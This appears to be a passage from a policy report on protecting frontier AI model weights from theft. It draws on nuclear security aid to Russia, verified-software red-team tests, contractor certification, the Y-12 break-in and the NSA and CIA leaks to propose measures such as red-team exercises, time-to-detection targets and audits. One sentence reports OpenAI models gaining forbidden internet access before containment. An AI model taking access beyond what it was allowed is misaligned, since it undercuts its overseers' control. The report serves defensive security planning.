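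Presidential attention seems to have helped. After Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in 2005 to speed up the work, the Department of Energy finished its upgrades at 25 Russian missile-force sites nearly two years early.

Access was a constant problem. American officials wanted to check that Russia was using the equipment properly, but Russia wanted to keep its secrets and refused to open two sites that held hundreds of tons of weapons-usable material. In December 2014, after American sanctions over Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) concluded that the Americans had completed many of their planned improvements but now knew little about the sites' condition. Outside experts thought the sites were probably still protected against intruders but not adequately against insiders.

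This is good evidence that one party can usefully pay for another's security. However, the results would be harder to check for model weights. Destroying a missile removes it permanently, but deleting one copy of a model achieves little if another remains. Stolen uranium also leaves a gap in the inventory, at least in principle, while a developer whose weights have been copied still has every file. A programme for weights would be easier in other ways. Terrorists or a state could build a bomb with as little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a tiny part of Russia's stock, whereas a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights. American developers are also subject to American law, so the government could require inspections as a condition of funding.

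### Vehicles that withstood a red team

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tried to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. One of its main contracts, led by the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, was worth about $18 million. The engineers replaced the critical software on a small quadcopter with formally verified code.

A red team had been able to take over the original quadcopter. It was then given six weeks and the full source code to attack the new version, but failed to take it over. The engineers later applied the same methods to an unmanned helicopter, and DARPA gave the attackers complete control of the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera. They could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls.

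The helicopter test is a useful model for weight enclaves because its starting assumption was that an attacker was already inside. It also shows that engineers don't have to verify everything, as long as the unverified software can't interfere with the critical parts. The small operating-system kernel at the centre of these vehicles had about 10,000 lines of code, and its original proof took around 20 person-years, a rate at which a billion lines would take two million person-years.

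HACMS is much weaker evidence that this approach can resist attacks by states. The attackers in the test had six weeks, while RAND assumes an OC5 team has several years, and the test didn't cover bribed engineers or altered chips. A vehicle's flight software also changes far less often than a research laboratory's code. The result supports paying for small verified components, but it doesn't show that anyone could secure a whole data centre this way.

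### Certifying the Pentagon's suppliers

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is an example of making companies pay. From the end of 2017, suppliers that held sensitive military information had to meet 110 security requirements, but the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that a sample of contractors didn't apply the rules consistently. The Pentagon announced CMMC that year so that outside assessors would check suppliers' compliance.

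The Pentagon published the first version of its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors in January 2020, cut the number of levels from five to three in late 2021, and began putting the requirement into contracts only in November 2025. Under the final rules, outside certification was due to become a common condition of contracts a year later. The Pentagon estimated that the scheme would cost around $4 billion a year, nearly all of it paid by companies. A small supplier would pay a little over $100,000 for a middle-level certification, on top of the cost of the security itself.

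A scheme for frontier developers could be much quicker because it would cover perhaps ten companies, rather than the more than 200,000 in the Pentagon's supply chain. Those companies could also easily afford a $100,000 assessment fee. But the middle level of CMMC is roughly a list of good ordinary practices, and checking whether a company could resist a leading state is far harder. The delay is more worrying, because the gap between CMMC's announcement and widespread outside certification is seven years, and a frontier model can be obsolete within one year.

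CMMC is too new to show whether certified companies lose fewer secrets, but the inspector general's findings show why self-certification is a poor basis for awarding public money.

### A well-guarded site that failed

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of America's highly enriched uranium. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences at night and reached the outside of the main storage building. They painted slogans on it and splashed it with blood before a guard confronted them. The building was two years old and had cost about $550 million. The nuclear security agency was spending roughly $700 million a year to protect its sites.

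The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the site had plenty of security equipment, but that staff had failed to maintain it and responded badly to alarms. A critical camera had been broken for about six months. False alarms were common, and some guards who heard the intruders hammering mistook them for maintenance workers. One contractor employed the guards while another repaired the cameras, and federal officials had relied too much on the contractors' assurances.

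In 2004 the inspector general reported that guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a 2003 exercise, so their good result did not show how well they could defend the site. A few weeks after the 2012 break-in, inspectors found a copy of a security test in a guard's vehicle before the guards were due to take it.

The activists didn't enter the building or take any uranium, so the inner defences may well have held. Still, the case is directly relevant to proposals to put SL5 data centres at Energy Department sites. Armed guards and thick walls would help against physical intruders, but the department can't assume that a site with a strong reputation is secure. An AI company that hosts its models there would also need to know who repairs what, and how quickly. The case is of little use for assessing the risk of remote hacking, which is a more likely way to steal weights.

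### The government's own stolen files

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of the tools released the following April helped spread the WannaCry attack and then NotPetya, which a White House official estimated had cost $10 billion. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

The CIA's loss is better documented. WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking tools in March 2017, and a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing them. An internal CIA review concluded that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of information in the spring of 2016. The weights of many frontier models would fit in 34 terabytes.

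The review called day-to-day security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and the stolen files were on a system that didn't monitor what its users did. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks published the files, nearly a year after the theft. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the same data and not published it, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

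Leaked hacking tools are probably the closest precedent because, like weights, they are files that their owner can't recall. The main difference, which makes weights more dangerous to lose, is that no repair would disable a stolen model, although defenders could fix particular flaws that it finds. A hacking tool stops working on computers whose owners have repaired the flaw it exploits, and Microsoft had issued a repair for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before that attack.

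These thefts mean that a state offering to guard private weights should first have to prove its own defences under the same tests. They don't show that companies would do better than the government.

### Why counting thefts doesn't work

The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) warns that "metrics cannot measure something that does not happen". Weight security has the further difficulty that an undetected theft looks the same as no theft.

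Some figures show how little a quiet period would reveal. In the earlier invented example, extra security cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Suppose that five developers each face those odds for five years, and that one theft in five comes to light. The chance that the public hears of no theft at all is then

without the extra security: (1 − 0.10 × 0.2)²⁵ = 60 per cent

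with it: (1 − 0.04 × 0.2)²⁵ = 82 per cent

Five years without a known theft would be the most likely outcome whether or not the programme had worked. A known theft wouldn't prove that the programme had failed, because even improved security leaves some risk.

The Academy recommends measuring an objective directly where possible, for example by counting dismantled missiles. If no natural unit exists, officials can construct a scale that measures the objective itself. The Academy's last choice is a proxy, which captures only part of the objective. Almost every available measure of weight security is a proxy, so a programme should use several and state in advance how each is supposed to relate to the risk of theft.

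The Academy also wants programmes to measure outputs as well as inputs. At a border, for example, changes in how many smugglers the guards catch are more informative than the amount of training material delivered. Similarly, the number of grants awarded or shielded rooms built would show that the money was spent, but an agency also needs to know whether models have become harder to steal.

### Attack exercises

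A red-team exercise comes closest to measuring that directly, but its result is meaningless without a description of the attackers. Two people with a week and no permission to trick employees will probably fail at almost any large company. Gekker and colleagues therefore want specifications to state the person-years of expertise, the budget and the permitted methods, which should include malware, deception and physical intrusion.

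They judge that commercial teams can imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that none can fully imitate OC5. A partial solution is to give the team a head start, such as an employee's login, the network access that an unknown software flaw would provide, entry to the building, or full knowledge of the system's design. The exercise then tests what would stop a top-level attacker who already had that advantage. It doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to gain the advantage, so the strength of the outer defences remains uncertain.

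Nevo's essay for IFP proposed quarterly exercises led by government specialists. Even at that rate, a run of failed attacks would be weak evidence of security. If a team with fixed resources succeeds with probability *p* in each exercise, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with *n* failures in a row.

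| Exercises without a successful theft | Time at four a year | Team's chance of success could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 20 | 5 years | 14% |
| 59 | Nearly 15 years | 5% |

This assumes that the exercises are independent and that the system stays the same, which it won't. Successful attacks are much more informative. If a small team steals a dummy file the size of the weights, the developer isn't safe from anyone stronger. An agency could also learn more from each exercise by recording how far the attackers got and which layer of defence stopped them.

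The share of faults that the company repairs on time is a better measure than the number a red team finds, because a more skilled team finds more. Gekker and colleagues suggest, for example, deadlines of two weeks for urgent faults and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by another attack to confirm that the repairs work. They also suggest running some exercises without telling the security team. The leaked scenarios at Y-12 show the risk of a team knowing about a test in advance.

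Exercises with an employee's login show what a bribed insider could do, but not how many employees would take the bribe. The Academy describes an unusual attempt to measure a similar willingness among 602 Russian scientists. The survey found that roughly 20 per cent would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and that Western assistance reduced the likelihood. Staff at AI companies could be asked in anonymous surveys whether strangers had offered them money for information, or whether they would report a colleague. The Academy cautions that people may decline to take part or give the answers they think are expected, so a change over time would be more informative than any single figure.

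### Time to detection

Detection speed is a good measure because it has an obvious target. The developer has to stop the theft before the thief finishes copying the weights. In the earlier example of a capped enclave, a thief with compressed weights needed about 18 days. A security team that takes three weeks to detect the theft would be too slow, while one that takes three days would have about 15 days left to stop it.

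The share of test attacks stopped in time is a better measure of success than the average time to detection. Suppose that a company detects four test attacks after one, one, two and 60 days. The median is a day and a half and the mean is 16 days, both below 18 days, yet a real thief would have succeeded in one case out of four. Attacks that nobody detects have to count as failures, because leaving them out would favour the companies that miss the most attacks.

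Agencies should also measure response time until someone has blocked the way out, because containment can come well after detection. OpenAI, for example, noticed its models' forbidden internet access weeks before it contained them.

This measure works less well for thefts that take minutes. If an employee walks out with a copy on a drive, detecting the theft the next day would be very fast by industry standards but still too late. These cases need tests of whether the defences prevent the theft.

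### Audits and lists of closed routes

An audit can cover things that attackers may never touch during an exercise, such as old backups or the vetting of new staff. Gekker and colleagues find that written AI security standards have multiplied while practical ways to check compliance have lagged. They want auditors to test what a company does instead of reading its policies. They also argue that a company's wish to protect its secrets shouldn't limit the scope of an audit when the risks are high, since auditors can hold clearances and work under strict data-handling rules.

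One possible model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Ten inspectors could cover five developers on the same basis. They would notice temporary shortcuts that an annual visit would miss. They might become too friendly with the people they inspect, but rotating them would reduce that risk.

The audits themselves need testing. Gekker and colleagues ask whether different auditors reach the same verdict on the same company, and whether companies with high scores have fewer incidents. Checking whether auditors agree is easy, but comparing incidents would take many years because there are so few developers and known thefts.

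The share of known attack routes that a developer has closed can also mislead if agencies report it as a measure of success. RAND listed 38 routes, so a company that had closed 36 could report 95 per cent, but a capable attacker would look for the other two and may know a route that isn't on the list. The percentage also depends on what counts as closed. In the American work in Russia, the Department of Energy reported by late 2006 that it had "secured" 175 buildings. It counted a building as secured after the rapid stage, and GAO found that 51 of the 175 still lacked some upgrades.

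| Way of counting | Progress by the end of fiscal 2006 |
|---|---|
| Buildings reported as "secured", out of those in the plan | 175 of 210, or 83% |
| Buildings with all their upgrades, out of those in the plan | 124 of 210, or 59% |
| Material in the "secured" buildings, compared with the former Soviet stock | About 300 of 600 metric tons, or half |

The plan left out the two sites that Russia had closed to the Americans, so those sites didn't lower the first two percentages. A list of attack routes is still useful for deciding what to do next. In public reports, an agency should describe the most serious routes that remain open, at least in general terms, instead of giving a single percentage.

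### Drills against the clock

Before an emergency, drills can test how quickly a developer could switch to SL5. The developer could move one research team and a dummy model onto the protected network without warning, and measure how long the team takes to resume useful work. A red team could then attack the new system, since a quick move fails if it leaves an old copy of the model on the ordinary network.

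In Russia, rapid and comprehensive upgrades together usually took two to three years, for buildings much simpler than a frontier data centre. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target for the full switch therefore looks realistic only for a developer that has finished most of the preparation.

Partial drills would be cheap enough to hold every year and would provide some of the missing evidence about how much research time strict security takes up. They would provide less evidence about whether a company would make the switch while its rivals carried on. An agency could test that decision separately by asking executives to work through a realistic warning and record who has the authority to order the change.

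### Signs that a programme is failing

Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may work towards whatever auditors measure and leave their real defences largely unchanged. The clearest sign of this compliance on paper is that a company's audit scores improve while red teams keep getting in by the same methods. Other signs are exceptions that managers renew every year and repairs marked as finished before anyone has tested them. An agency could hold back part of its payment until the repairs pass a retest.

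Some details have to stay secret because a list of unrepaired faults would help a thief, but secrecy can also protect bad work. The public learned about the CIA's lax practices only in 2020, when Senator Ron Wyden released part of the review. GAO dealt with a similar problem by producing a classified report on Russian security and then a public version without the sensitive details. A weight-security programme could do the same, and publish how many exercises it ran, how many reached the dummy weights and how many repairs were overdue. Congress should worry if an agency won't give those numbers even to members and staff with clearances.

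Few people understand this kind of security, and many of them, including Gekker, work for companies that sell it. Barring everyone with an interest from writing the standard would leave too little expertise, so separating the roles is more practical. American law restricts the consulting services that accounting firms can sell to the companies they audit, and a similar rule could stop a security firm from designing a developer's defences and then certifying them. Officials should be suspicious of any requirement that only one product can meet, or of a pass mark set by companies that sell help in reaching it.

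Public money can replace private security spending instead of adding to it. If a developer that spends $300 million a year on security receives $100 million in public funding and cuts its own spending to $220 million, the total rises by only $20 million. An agency can detect this only if it records what the company was spending beforehand. Even steady spending may be a bad sign if the company has doubled its computing and staff in the meantime.

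Security can also suffer when public money stops. Congress wanted Russia to take over the upkeep of its American-funded security systems by 2013, a deadline later extended to 2018, but the cooperation collapsed before then. GAO's experts doubted that Russian funding had made up for the loss. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, had told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that the United States would lose its large investment if the recipients didn't maintain high security themselves. A grant for weight security should therefore name who will pay for repairs, software updates and retesting once it ends.
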